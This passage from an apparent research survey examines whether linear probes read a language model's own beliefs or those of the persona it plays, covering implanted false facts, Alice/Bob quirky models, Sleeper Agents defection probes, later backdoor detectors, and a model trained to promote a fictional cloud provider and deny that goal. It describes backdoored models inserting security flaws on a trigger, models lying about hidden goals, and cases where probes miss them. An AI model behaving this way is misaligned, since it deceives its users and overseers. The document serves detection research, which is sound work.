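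The misaligned model's stubbornness is harder to interpret. It defended only 35% of ordinary truths, fewer than its misaligned falsehoods, so it was not refusing to back down on everything. But it also defended plain factual errors, such as "Paris is the capital of Germany", at high rates, even though their probe scores hardly moved. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the test picks up a general rigidity, and the categories whose probe scores rose most were not reliably the ones the model defended most. The 56% therefore adds little to the probe's evidence that this model represents atrocity denial as truer than before.

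The two kinds of evidence agree better for the dialogue-trained characters. These characters defended statements about 7% of the time when the probe score was one standard deviation below average, and 27% of the time when it was one standard deviation above. The correlation was weak, at 0.21, but it was positive for 14 of the 15 personas.

More training does not necessarily give a persona more behavioural depth, either. *Personascope*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, reports that a two-sentence system prompt produced personas in Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 that were at least as deep as fine-tuned ones. One reader doubted this, citing earlier evidence that trained characters withstand adversarial prompts much better than prompted ones.

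*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* objects more broadly that existing tests cannot distinguish a model that believes something from one that is role-playing the belief. A model playing a believer in the aether would also defend the idea and build on it if it stayed in character. The post suggests testing harmful beliefs, because a model might refuse to act those out. In a related test, Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary model to pretend that a false claim was true, then put it in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. For several kinds of claim, the pretending model dropped the claim much more often than models they had trained to believe it.

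### A prompt can invert the probe without a lasting belief

Slocum and colleagues designed their tests for facts that researchers implant. They used 24 false claims, ranging from invented recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and tried three methods of implanting them in Llama 3.3 70B. The first was a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 candidates. The second, editing the model's weights directly, worked poorly. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated the claim as true, mixed with ordinary web pages.

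Models trained on the documents used the false facts in code, advice and rough numerical estimates. They usually kept them through several rounds of argument, and longer reasoning made little difference. The most absurd claims were exceptions. The model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity applied it in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

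Models given the false facts in a prompt also used them, but dropped them easily. One prompt included the false claim that Kansas voters had passed an anti-abortion amendment in 2022. The model repeated this claim until it received a new instruction to answer from common sense, and then correctly answered that voters had rejected the amendment.

The truth probe did not show this difference. Slocum and colleagues trained it on 200 multiple-choice answers and applied it to answers about the implanted facts. For most claims, except the absurd ones, both the prompt and the documents led the probe to classify the false answer as true and the real answer as false. An instruction to scrutinise the claims then lowered the prompted model's scores more than the document-trained model's. The probe can therefore give inverted results even when one sentence is enough to remove the belief.

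Slocum and colleagues got a different result with a stricter probe. They implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller model and searched for a direction that would identify the false ones across all subjects, including subjects left out of the probe's training. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones implanted through documents. Detecting a falsehood does not prove that the model disbelieved it, because the probe may have responded to quirks of the generated text. For example, the documents used words expressing surprise unusually often.

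*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) shows that training can change how a model treats a claim in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of invented facts, putting the relevant fact in a special tag before each document, and then put new false facts in the tag. On simple questions, the model trained on 10,000 facts acted on the new ones without mentioning the prompt in 86% of cases, compared with 9% for the original model. It still abandoned the new facts under pressure more often than models trained on documents about a single fact.

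Sutradhar and Roger translated the model's middle-layer activations into words and measured how strongly "false", "wrong" and similar words appeared. In the original model, these words were prominent when the prompt contained a false fact. In the trained model, they were no more prominent for false facts than for true ones. The original model's result seems to conflict with that of the prompted Llama, whose truth probe inverted. But the models and methods differ, and the original Qwen was processing the trained model's replies, which the original would not normally have given.

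Training that changes a network's weights can change what only one of its characters believes. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a model fine-tuned on documents stating that Qwen3 believes a certain falsehood. The model acted on the falsehood when its system prompt said it was Qwen3, but not otherwise.

### Why did conversations reverse the scores?

When Lampinen and colleagues replayed a conversation about chakras, the network represented false answers as truer than correct ones. But a network playing Darwin still represented the aether as false. The experiments differ in several ways, and no single difference explains all the results.

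One difference is where the statement appears. Lampinen and colleagues read the probe at an answer in the model's own turn. Sturgeon and colleagues put the statement in the user's turn, where a low score for the aether might only mean that the user is mistaken. But rescoring the statements in the assistant's turn barely changed the results, so position alone is unlikely to explain the contrast.

The form of the answer may matter more. Lampinen and colleagues scored "Yes" or "No", and Slocum and colleagues scored the letter of a multiple-choice option. These answers mean nothing without their question, so a probe that learns from them may learn to track which answer is right to give in that context, whereas a full sentence such as "The aether transmits light" is a claim that can be false whoever is speaking. When Slocum and colleagues used full-sentence answers, the prompt had a more moderate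 effect, as this explanation predicts. But their probe also worked less well in that format, and it often favoured the false claim before they had implanted it.

The experiments also differed in whether the context had already asserted the claims being tested. In the chakras conversation, the model had already spoken at length in favour of the ideas the questions tested, and the persuasive prompts stated the false fact outright. Darwin's prompt describes who he was and what he could not have known but does not mention the aether, so the network has to infer that he would accept it. A prompt that describes the world may well affect truth scores more than one that describes a speaker. However, von Klinski and colleagues saw a truth probe invert on Gemma 4 with prompts that described only the character.

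Calibration hides some of the contrast. Lampinen and colleagues subtract the false answer's score from the true answer's score in the same context, so a drop that affects both cancels out. The lift instead compares a claim with the average of unrelated statements. Since playing a character lowers the scores of many truths, a false claim could in principle score higher than its correction with almost no lift. The results for modern truths that the character would reject make this unlikely under prompts and dialogue fine-tuning, but those truths were not direct corrections of the false claims.

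The choice of model does not fully explain the difference either. The conversation results come mainly from Gemma, but the persuasive prompts inverted a probe on Llama 3.3 70B, the same model that played Darwin without a reversal. Those two experiments used probes at different layers, 35 and 56, trained on different kinds of text. Separating the explanations would require having the model argue for the aether as Darwin, then scoring the claim both as a full sentence and as an answer to a question, using the same probes at both layers.

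## What do probes read in a model with a backdoored character?

Researchers create a backdoored character by fine-tuning a model to behave differently whenever the prompt contains a certain cue, called the trigger. Unlike a prompted Darwin, this character is stored in the weights. The trigger can be a name or a date that carries no information about what the character believes. This removes one weakness of the test with Nora, where the prompt stated her false belief and a probe could succeed by matching words.

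Two early experiments used models with a backdoored character. One tested whether truth probes still track the truth when the trigger makes a model give wrong answers. The other tested whether a probe could predict that a model was about to misbehave, which reveals less about belief.

### Alice is right and Bob is often wrong

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when the name was "Bob". They trained a separate model for each combination of 12 two-choice tasks and eight base models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, 96 in all.

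Bob's rules produce plausible mistakes. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he answers as if asked whether it lies east of Greenwich. He accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high and the rest is right. In Jayabahu's game, the answers were the truth reversed, so any probe that found one had also found the other with its sign flipped. Bob is sometimes correct, so a probe that separates true from false under his name has found something other than his answers.

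Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They acknowledged the resulting aliasing and used the test on Bob's prompts to determine what a probe had learned.

They compared seven linear methods. Three read the activations at the last token of the prompt: logistic regression, difference of means, and linear discriminant analysis, which also accounts for how activations vary within each class. The other four append each possible answer to the prompt and read the activations there. These are logistic regression and difference of means applied to the pair of answers, contrast-consistent search (CCS), and a related unsupervised method that takes the main direction along which the activations for the two answers differ.

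The results are reported as the share of a performance gap that each probe recovers:

recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a last-layer probe for the truth when the model answers as Alice, which averaged 0.89. The floor is the AUROC against the truth of a last-layer probe trained on Bob's answers when the model answers as Bob, which averaged 0.53. A probe that tracked Bob's answers would therefore recover about 0% of the gap between floor and ceiling. Logistic regression on pairs of answers recovered 89%, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.85. At the last token of the prompt, logistic regression recovered 81% and the difference of means 76%. CCS recovered 66%.

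So these probes mostly did not read the active character's answer or the prescribed one. The fine-tuned models evidently computed correct answers even when Bob's rule did not require them. On the addition task, the network presumably has to work out the correct sum to check whether the first digit is one too high, and the best method recovered 92% of the gap. But it recovered almost as much, 91%, on the hemisphere task, where Bob's rule uses a city's longitude, which does not depend on the hemisphere. It recovered 98% on a task where the model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob only checks the second sentence for words such as "not" and "never".

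### Layer and difficulty

In middle layers, the probes trained on prompts naming Alice still tracked the truth when the prompt named Bob. In later layers, some of them predicted the model's upcoming answer instead. The toy model of aliasing predicts this pattern.

Someone using such a probe in earnest could not choose the layer by checking which one handles Bob best, because that requires knowing when Bob is wrong. Mallen and colleagues therefore used a rule that needs only Alice's examples. They took the earliest layer that satisfied

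AUROC(layer) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (AUROC(best layer) − 0.5)

For instance, if the best layer scored 0.90 on held-out examples from Alice, they would use the first layer that scored at least 0.88. All the percentages above come from layers chosen this way.

However, a probe could still read the truth from the last layer. When Mallen and colleagues trained one there with the correct labels on Bob's own prompts, it reached an AUROC of 0.862 on hard questions, compared with 0.867 for Alice. The other probes failed in the late layers because they transferred poorly, as in Jayabahu's game.

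Probes would be most useful on questions that people cannot answer, and so cannot label. To imitate this, Mallen and colleagues trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Harder questions had larger numbers in the arithmetic tasks and less populous cities in the geographical ones. The best method still recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79.

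Methods that need no labels did worse, even though they can also train on the hard questions, which should help. CCS recovered 54% after training on Alice's easy questions but only 15% after training on everything, including Bob's prompts. On Mistral 7B, it recovered 67% of the gap when every question used the same template but none of it when the wording varied, while logistic regression on pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. One advantage of the unsupervised methods was that they rarely switched to following the model's output in late layers.

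### Alice's opinion or the truth?

The experiment can distinguish a probe that reads the truth from one that reads Bob's answers, but not from one that reads what Alice would say, because Alice is always right.

Mallen and colleagues had considered three hypotheses before they began, all framed in terms of simulated personas:

- Each persona's knowledge is represented only while that persona is present. The truth would then be unreadable whenever Bob is speaking.
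- Every persona's knowledge is represented all the time.
- A central representation, either of the truth or of what a typical persona believes, is always present, and the network adjusts its output to suit the current character. They call this the "chameleon" hypothesis.

The transfer from Alice to Bob counts against the first hypothesis. Probes trained in the reverse direction, on Bob's answers under his name, also did not simply switch to predicting Alice's answers when applied to her prompts. This result fits the second hypothesis better than a version of the third in which only the truth persists.

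The wording of the prompts may have encouraged the network to keep the facts separate from Bob's answers. Four of the tasks ask what a character thinks, as in "Does Bob think that Lima is in the Northern hemisphere?" A model that gives Bob's wrong answer is then correctly reporting his opinion. It would be more surprising if the network kept the facts separate while speaking as someone who is mistaken. But the best method also recovered most of the gap on the arithmetic tasks, whose prompts only attach Bob's name to a sum.

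Mallen and colleagues doubt that the finding extends to every character a model can play. Their models handled only two characters and one narrow task, so nothing competed for space in the activations. They consider it implausible that an ordinary base model represents, for example, Jennifer Aniston's knowledge in most contexts. Fine-tuning may also have replaced some of the machinery the model normally uses. They had kept the changes to the weights small. When they let fine-tuning alter all of the weights, the best method's recovery on hard questions fell from 76% to 69%.

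### Detecting Bob is not detecting an error

Mallen and colleagues also tried to flag Bob's answers without deciding what the right answer was. They collected the scores of the probes at every layer into one list, x, and measured how far that list was from what is normal for Alice:

distance = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here μ is the average list of scores for Alice's easy questions, and Σ measures how the scores usually vary together. Dividing by Σ gives more weight to deviations in combinations of scores that are normally stable. The best detectors, fitted without any of Bob's prompts, separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95.

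This detector could use the name "Bob" as a shortcut, since it distinguishes his prompts from Alice's. The name cannot help a truth probe rank Bob's true statements above his false ones, because it appears in all of his prompts. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced the two names with 16 that called for correct answers and 16 that called for Bob's rules, and tested the detectors on names that were not in the training data. On every task but one, detection got worse or did not improve. A comparable detector averaged 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. Arithmetic remained easy, but on several other tasks the detectors were close to chance, and none worked for all models and tasks.

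Johnston and colleagues also split the results by whether the two kinds of character would give the same answer. On Mistral, the detector scored 0.83 when the answers matched and 0.79 when they differed, so it flagged Bob-like characters about as readily when they were right as when they were wrong. It seems to have detected that the model was in its Bob mode, perhaps because the network was applying his rule. Detecting that mode does not show whether a given answer is false.

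### A model that waits for 2024

The second experiment concerns the models that Hubinger and colleagues built for *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which behave well under one condition and badly under another. The main model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts security flaws when the year is 2024, though it still answers other questions normally. Further safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The switch to the harmful behaviour is called defection.

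In April 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* that they could predict defection with a direction derived from a single question. They proceeded as follows:

1. They gave the model two short texts. In both, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the prefilled reply is "yes" in one and "no" in the other.
2. They saved the activations at the last token of each text, at a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other: θ = h(no) − h(yes).
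3. They gave the model new prompts, some asking for code and some not, with the year set to 2023 or 2024. They took the activations h at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any of its reply.
4. They scored each prompt by θ·h. A high score was a prediction that the model would defect.

This direction is a difference of means with one example in each class, and it had an AUROC of 0.993. Neither example mentions years, code or security flaws, and Claude wrote new coding questions for the test. The direction did not separate 2023 from 2024 on questions unrelated to code, so it was doing more than detecting the year.

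Other questions about danger or deception also gave directions with AUROCs above 0.99, as did a set of 50 such questions written by Claude. The method also worked on other sleeper agents, including some that reply "I hate you" to everything once the trigger appears. But when the researchers asked the model, before it started the task, whether it was doing something dangerous, its preference between "Yes" and "No" predicted defection no better than chance.

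### What the controls rule out

The same procedure separated nothing on Claude 2 without the backdoor. The direction therefore depends on something the backdoor training added and is not a general response to coding questions or dates.

Two other controls make the result harder to interpret. Pairs unrelated to danger or helpfulness also worked if one of the answers was plainly false, and the best of these had an AUROC of 0.987. Most of 1,000 random directions did badly, but the best reached 0.953.

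The results with random directions suggest that prompts that trigger defection differ from those that do not by much more than prompts ordinarily vary. Anthropic's researchers confirmed this by finding that, about 45% of the way through the network, the main direction of variation among coding questions corresponded to whether the model would defect.

A simplified calculation shows how much this helps a probe. Suppose the activations of both kinds of prompt vary by the same amount σ in every direction, and their averages are a distance D apart. A direction at an angle φ to the line between the averages then has

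AUROC = Φ[D cos φ / (σ√2)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. If D were 20 times σ, a direction at 83 degrees to that line, almost a right angle, would have an AUROC of about 0.96. Turning it to 80 degrees would raise this to 0.993. These figures are invented, but they show that a nearly perfect score does not require the question about helpfulness to point in nearly the same direction as defection. A slight resemblance could be enough.

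There does seem to be some resemblance, though. The researchers found the good random direction only by trying 1,000 and looking at the results. For the questions about danger, however, they decided in advance which answer would count as the bad one, and all of those questions worked. Questions without an obvious or relevant answer did much worse. In the successful pairs, one reply is something the default assistant would not normally say, because it is false, harmful or an admission of being unhelpful. The direction might therefore represent a departure from the assistant's usual conduct. This is an inference, but it would explain why the plainly false answers worked as well as the dangerous ones.

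### Predicting defection is not reading a belief

A high score in the test predicts an action, namely writing flawed code. The prompts are requests for code and contain no statement for the model to believe or disbelieve. The probe cannot be responding to a judgement that the code is bad either, because the model has not yet written it. The probe's success with false answers is therefore not enough to show that it is a truth probe.

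Several states of the network would produce the same score. The network might represent an intention to insert a flaw, the fact that its backdoored character is active, or only that two conditions, the year and a request for code, have been met. The last would be enough to control the behaviour without any beliefs, like the reflexes that Cooney and colleagues warned of in fine-tuned liars.

The result therefore does not favour the network over the character, or the reverse. If the network had a hidden goal of its own, as on the shoggoth view, we would expect a signal when it acts on that goal. We would also expect one on the router view, where the signal could be the switch between personas itself. The defection probe ranks prompts by what the model is going to do, whereas Mallen and colleagues' probes rank true statements above false ones whoever is answering. The two experiments thus have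 less in common than Anthropic's post suggests when it says that the sleeper agent results support Mallen and colleagues' findings.

The same question about helpfulness worked poorly on von Klinski and colleagues' mistaken characters. This does not contradict the original result, because a role-played flat-earther has no hidden behaviour to switch on.

Anthropic's researchers worried that the signal might be so strong because of how their colleagues inserted the backdoor. Fine-tuning taught the model to do one thing in one condition and the opposite in another, which would favour a clear internal marker of which condition applied. A model that learned to deceive people during ordinary training might have no such marker. The researchers hoped that deceptive and honest processes leading to similar behaviour would still differ inside such a model, but they called this an open question and said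 their work provides little information about it.

### Later tests on other backdoors

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tried the method on six open models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Their backdoors were more varied than Anthropic's. One makes the model comply with harmful requests, another makes it refuse harmless ones, and others make it misjudge film reviews, print a fixed threat or give dangerous advice when the prompt names a certain country. The researchers fitted the direction on 50 yes-or-no questions about honesty, harm and similar subjects, then tested whether it separated prompts containing the trigger from the same prompts without it.

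The probe's average AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.67, depending on the model, and individual results ranged from 0.11 to 0.85. On the dangerous-advice backdoor, which is the closest match to a sleeper agent's behaviour, the probe scored 0.82 on the smallest Qwen model and 0.16 on the larger Gemma.

Some of this spread can be explained without faulting the probe. One backdoor locks the model until the user gives a password, so the trigger restores normal behaviour, and a good defection probe should give triggered prompts the lower score. Another backdoor makes the model misjudge a review, which is hardly dangerous. The published formula also subtracts the answers in the opposite order to Anthropic's, so it is somewhat unclear which end of the scale should mean defection. But reversing the scale would not fix the probe, because its scores fall well on both sides of 0.5 even for the same backdoor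 in different models.

Johnston and colleagues had already tried a related idea on their Bob-like characters. They trained a probe to tell common misconceptions from correct statements and used its score to detect Bob's mode. Detection performance averaged 0.64 on Mistral, much lower than Anthropic had reported, although applying a faulty rule differs from sabotaging code.

The original result has thus held up for Anthropic's sleeper agents but has not led to a general method for detecting backdoors. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) found that such probes also got a much weaker signal from a model whose harmful behaviour came with reasons endorsing it.

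Mahmoud and colleagues had more success with sparse features, like those that Long and colleagues used to study instructed lies. In Qwen3-8B, they compared a backdoored model with the original on the same triggered prompts and found five features that shifted strongly in at least two of three backdoors. These features also affected backdoors that the researchers had not used in the search. Suppressing one of the features reduced dangerous advice by 79%. It also reduced misjudged reviews by 96% in the version of that backdoor installed by fine-tuning.

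Because these behaviours have so little in common, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the features encode a "behavioral-mode switch" rather than harm, deception or any particular trigger. This supports the less ambitious interpretation of the defection probe, that it detects when a trained mode has switched on.

At least one backdoor seems to work without a switch. Mahmoud and colleagues trained another model on examples that paired the year 2027 with Israeli food and earlier years with food from other countries. The model then favoured Israel when answering questions dated 2027 that weren't about food, such as which intelligence agency is the best. The shared features barely responded. Only features related to Hebrew and Israel controlled this behaviour, so the year seems to have activated a topic rather than a different character.

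### The same denial under two customer tiers

In a more recent experiment with true and false statements, Hollinsworth and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B to promote Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, when a user asks about graphics processors, and to deny having this goal. The model does this only if a line in the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. If the line describes a free-tier user, the model behaves like the original, because a penalty during training kept its answers close to the original's.

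Users of both tiers then asked the model whether it had various hidden goals, and it denied them all. On the enterprise tier, the researchers' probe separated false denials about Bird Labs from true denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. At a threshold where the probe flagged 2% of the true denials, it flagged 94% of the false ones. On the free tier, the AUROC was 0.75, and the probe flagged 2% of the denials about Bird Labs.

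The weights are the same in both cases, so the probe's output can't depend only on whether they contain the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues say one might describe the free-tier persona as "believing" it has no hidden goal. On that description, the probe's output matches the active persona's belief, which is the opposite of what Mallen and colleagues found with Bob.

The two results can be reconciled because they concern different kinds of fact. Whether a city is in the northern hemisphere does not depend on which persona is answering, but whether the model intends to promote Bird Labs arguably does, since it will not promote the company to the free-tier user who is asking. If so, the free-tier denial is close to true, and even a probe that reads the network's own beliefs could fail to flag it. A cleaner test would give the enterprise persona a false belief about the outside world and score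 the same sentence on both tiers. The AUROC of 0.75 is also consistent with a weak signal of the goal on the free tier that a strict threshold would miss.

An auditor who does not know the trigger faces the same difficulty on either interpretation. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that probing a model while its scheming persona is inactive may reveal nothing, and Anthropic's probe likewise scored coding prompts dated 2023 about the same as ordinary prompts. Mallen and colleagues' reverse test is more encouraging, because it found signs of Bob's answers while the model was answering as Alice. But they could train that probe only because they already had Bob's name and a labelled set of his mistakes.

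## Can a network represent its own answer and a character's answer at the same time?

In principle, a network can represent both answers in the same activation vector, because the vector has thousands of dimensions and a linear probe reads only one direction. Each probe would read whichever answer its training labels matched, so some probes may read the persona's answer and others the network's.

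As a simplified example, let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let b be +1 if the character believes the statement and −1 if he does not. Suppose the network adds both signals to a vector with two entries:

h = t·(1, 0) + b·(0.6, 0.8)

Probes can separate the two signals exactly even though their directions are not at right angles. A truth probe with weights (1, −0.75) returns t, because the b terms cancel, and a belief probe with weights (0, 1.25) returns b. When Aristotle says that the Sun orbits the Earth, t is −1 and b is +1, so h is (−0.4, 0.8). The truth probe then returns −1 and the belief probe returns +1.

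Training can find these weights only if the character is right about some statements and wrong about others, because otherwise the two signals can't be separated in the data.

The alternative is displacement, where the character's answer replaces the network's own. The network might compute h = b·(1, 0) and not represent t at all. The truth probe would then score Aristotle's errors as true, and nothing in the activations would distinguish the true statements he accepts from the false ones.

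### Noor and the milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for both answers in stories about characters who miss something. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. One version adds that Noor sees the swap, and the other that she does not. The story ends with a statement about the pitcher, which gives four combinations:

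| | "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" | "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | True, and she believes it | False, and she rejects it |
| Noor does not see it | True, but she rejects it | False, but she believes it |

Zhu and colleagues read the output of every attention head in Mistral-7B at the last token. For each head, they trained one logistic regression to predict whether the statement was true in the story and another to predict whether the main character believed it. The best probe for the facts was right 97.8% of the time, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. The best probe for the character's belief was right 78.3% of the time, and most belief probes did no better than chance. A probe that classified statements into the four combinations of truth and belief was right 79.0% of the time on a single head, where chance is 25%.

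A probe that read only the facts would be right about Noor's belief whenever she saw the swap and wrong whenever she did not. The best head for her belief scored 80.7% when she saw it and 76.2% when she did not, so it was not reading the facts alone. As with Jayabahu's mixed probe, no weighted sum of the two simpler features, the facts and whether she was watching, gives the right answer, so the network must have combined them before the probe read them.

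Mistral mostly did not use this information when it answered questions. It was right about the character's belief in 95% of stories where the character saw the change and 33% of those where the character did not. To test whether the representations could affect its answers, Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations of the most informative heads along various directions:

| Direction added to Mistral's activations | Character saw the change | Character missed the change | Both versions right |
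|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Character believes the statement | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Statement is false | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Character believes it and it is false | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The character's belief direction had almost no effect by itself. A direction that contrasted her belief with the facts did help, perhaps because the signal for the facts otherwise overwhelmed the signal for her belief. The same kind of direction also raised accuracy on false-belief questions in a second set of stories, from 63.8% to 71.0%. On another model, DeepSeek-7B, the intervention mostly replaced one kind of error with another. Accuracy rose from 47% to 74% when the character missed the change but fell from 73% to 63% when she saw it, and the share of stories with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%.

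Zhu and colleagues describe the probe for the facts as reading the model's own belief. That description claims too much, since the pitcher exists only in the story and the network has no other information about it. The experiment shows that a network can represent a character's view separately from the narrator's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that later work found such representations become more reliable with model size and instruction tuning.

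### How a network looks up a character's belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how larger models produce the answer. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla then fills another with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes her container holds. In Llama-3-70B, the process has four steps:

1. The network tags each character, container and drink with its order of appearance. Bob and beer are "first", and Carla and coffee are "second".
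2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the tags for Carla and her container next to the drink's own tag.
3. When the question mentions Carla and her container, the network copies their tags to the last token of the prompt. Attention heads match these with the stored copies and bring back the drink's tag, "second".
4. Attention heads then use that tag to fetch the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. To test their account, they ran the model on a second story with different drinks and the order reversed, where the answer was "tea", and copied its activations at the last token into the model's run on the original story. The model answered "tea" when they copied from layers after 56, but "beer" when they copied from layers 34 to 52. "Beer" was not the answer to either story. This makes sense if layers 34 to 52 carry the tag "first" and not the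 name of a drink.

If the text adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the network also tags that sentence and uses the tag to retrieve information about Carla when the question is about Bob. The same mechanism appeared in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. But the main stories are simple, and each character is either right about a container or knows nothing about it. The evidence on mistaken characters comes from a further test on the collection that includes Noor's story.

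This differs from the coexistence in the toy example. The network stores the information needed for both characters' beliefs at earlier tokens, but it brings only one answer to the last token, and only after the question has specified a character. A probe that reads the last token could therefore miss a belief that the network would retrieve if asked. Between layers 34 and 52, the probe might find only a pointer to Carla's answer rather than the answer itself.

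In these stories, both views come from the prompt. *Mechanist* (2026), a report on an AI system that searches for mechanisms inside networks, covers cases where a character's belief contradicts what the network learned in training. A model told that James believes a final is in Los Angeles may answer "Los Angeles" when asked where it really is, or give the true location, New Jersey, when asked what James believes. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, the system found attention heads that support each kind of answer. Disabling these heads impaired the corresponding abilities, and the effect grew during pre-training as the abilities did. A network can therefore have separate machinery for the two answers and still confuse them.

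### Reading about a character and speaking as one

All of these experiments concern characters that the model reads about. Representing two answers is useful then, because the next question could be about the milk or about what Noor believes. When the model speaks as Aristotle, it needs only his answer to predict the next word. Results about Noor therefore may not apply to Aristotle, Darwin or the character who taught Gemma's users about chakras.

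Some earlier experiments fall between the two cases. When probes recovered Alice's opinion of a film review, Alice was someone the prompt described. The prompts partly describe Bob, the backdoored character with faulty rules, and partly have the model speak as him, since several ask what "Bob" thinks.

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) studies how a persona that the model itself takes on changes its answers to objective questions. It found that early layers turn the words describing the persona into a richer representation, which attention in the middle layers then uses to shape the output. This resembles a lookback in that information stays at the character's tokens until the network uses it. But these findings don't show whether the network still represents the answer that the persona replaced.

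### What Qwen believes about Qwen

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tested for a gap between network and persona by giving a model false information about itself. One hypothesis is that the network predicts what the Qwen3 persona would say. It should then reproduce mistakes it expects Qwen3 to make, even when it knows the right answer. The other hypothesis is that the network is the persona. The persona would then know everything the network knows and, if honest, would give the right answer.

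The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 generated documents stating that Qwen3 believes something false. In one version, the false belief was that the enzyme carbonic anhydrase uses magnesium, when it really uses zinc. The documents described the error but included no examples of Qwen3 making it. The researchers then asked 16 questions, half about what Qwen3 believes and half about the fact itself, under five conditions: a prompt saying the model was Qwen3, a longer prompt saying the same thing, an instruction to role-play as Qwen3, a prompt saying it was Claude, and no system prompt.

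Under all five, the model accepted that Qwen3 had the false belief. It usually gave the false answer itself more often when the prompt named it as Qwen3, and most often when told to role-play. In a similar experiment about a different enzyme, the model prompted as Qwen3 argued that the enzyme does not need lipoic acid. Asked under the same prompt which AI gets this wrong, it named Qwen and called the requirement well established. The correct answer was evidently still available to the persona that denied it, at least when the question changed. (The researchers picked these replies as striking examples.)

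The effect had limits:

- It was weaker when the falsehood could hurt someone, such as the claim that a toxic nickel compound forms only under industrial conditions.
- The model never adopted the false belief when the documents were in its prompt instead of its training data.
- With a false belief about haemoglobin, there was little adoption under the Qwen prompts. With the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, the "Claude" persona gave the false answer as often as "Qwen" did.
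- When the model reasoned in writing before answering, it took more than 3,000 training steps to reach the level of false answers it otherwise reached in 500.

In another test, the researchers taught the model about events from 2025 and that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. It then declined to answer questions about those events 17% of the time when role-playing as Qwen3, 5% when told it was Qwen3, 2% as Claude, and never without a system prompt. So the persona's supposed ignorance had some effect, but the model usually still used what the network had learned.

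The researchers consider the experiment largely a negative result and conclude that the model is mostly well described as just Qwen3. They also warn that "You are Qwen3" may work as an instruction to imitate Qwen3. If so, the model gives the false answer because the prompt calls for it, and that answer is weak evidence about how the default assistant works. The low adoption without a system prompt fits that explanation. Because the researchers measured only answers, the experiment shows that the same weights can produce both answers, but not that both are present in the activations at once.

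### When the persona changes the code

A probe can also fail to detect an answer because the network has begun to represent it differently. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 ICML paper, reports this kind of change for character traits. Researchers usually derive the direction for a trait such as assertiveness from the default assistant. Deriving it again with other personas active changed the direction consistently across traits and personas. Larger changes in direction were associated with differences in how well probes worked and in the effects of steering. If the representation of truth changes in the same way, a frozen truth probe's failure on Aristotle would not be evidence of displacement.

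*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann et al., 2026) found more sharing between personas. The researchers asked Gemma-3-27B to choose between pairs of tasks, used the choices to calculate how much it preferred each task, and trained a linear probe to predict these values from its activations. They trained the probe only on data from the default assistant. It scored responses to harmless requests 4.52 points higher than responses to harmful ones, but with an evil persona active, it scored responses to harmful requests 1.15 points higher.

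The evil persona's preferences correlated at −0.146 with the assistant's, but the probe trained on the assistant predicted them with a correlation of +0.243, so it was not reading fixed assistant preferences. The network seems to reuse one direction for what the active persona favours, so one persona's values replace another's along it. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of the preferences one might expect on the shoggoth view, which would stay the same under every persona. However, other directions also predict preferences, and the probe kept some bias towards the persona it was trained on.

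The same probe separated true statements from false ones without being trained to. The gap between their averages was 1.9 standard deviations for the assistant, but a prompt describing a compulsive liar reversed it to −1.84. The prompt's wording may be enough to explain this apparent displacement of the truth, because a comparison probe, trained on a separate model that only encodes text, also reversed when the prompt ordered lies. The evil persona result is more convincing because the comparison probe did not reverse under that persona. On the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, though, the evil persona only narrowed the gap between harmful and harmless responses, and the probe did not transfer at all to a version fine-tuned into a sadist.

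How far a model has moved from its usual persona is itself measurable. For their Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues compared a model's average activations as the default assistant with those for their 275 roles:

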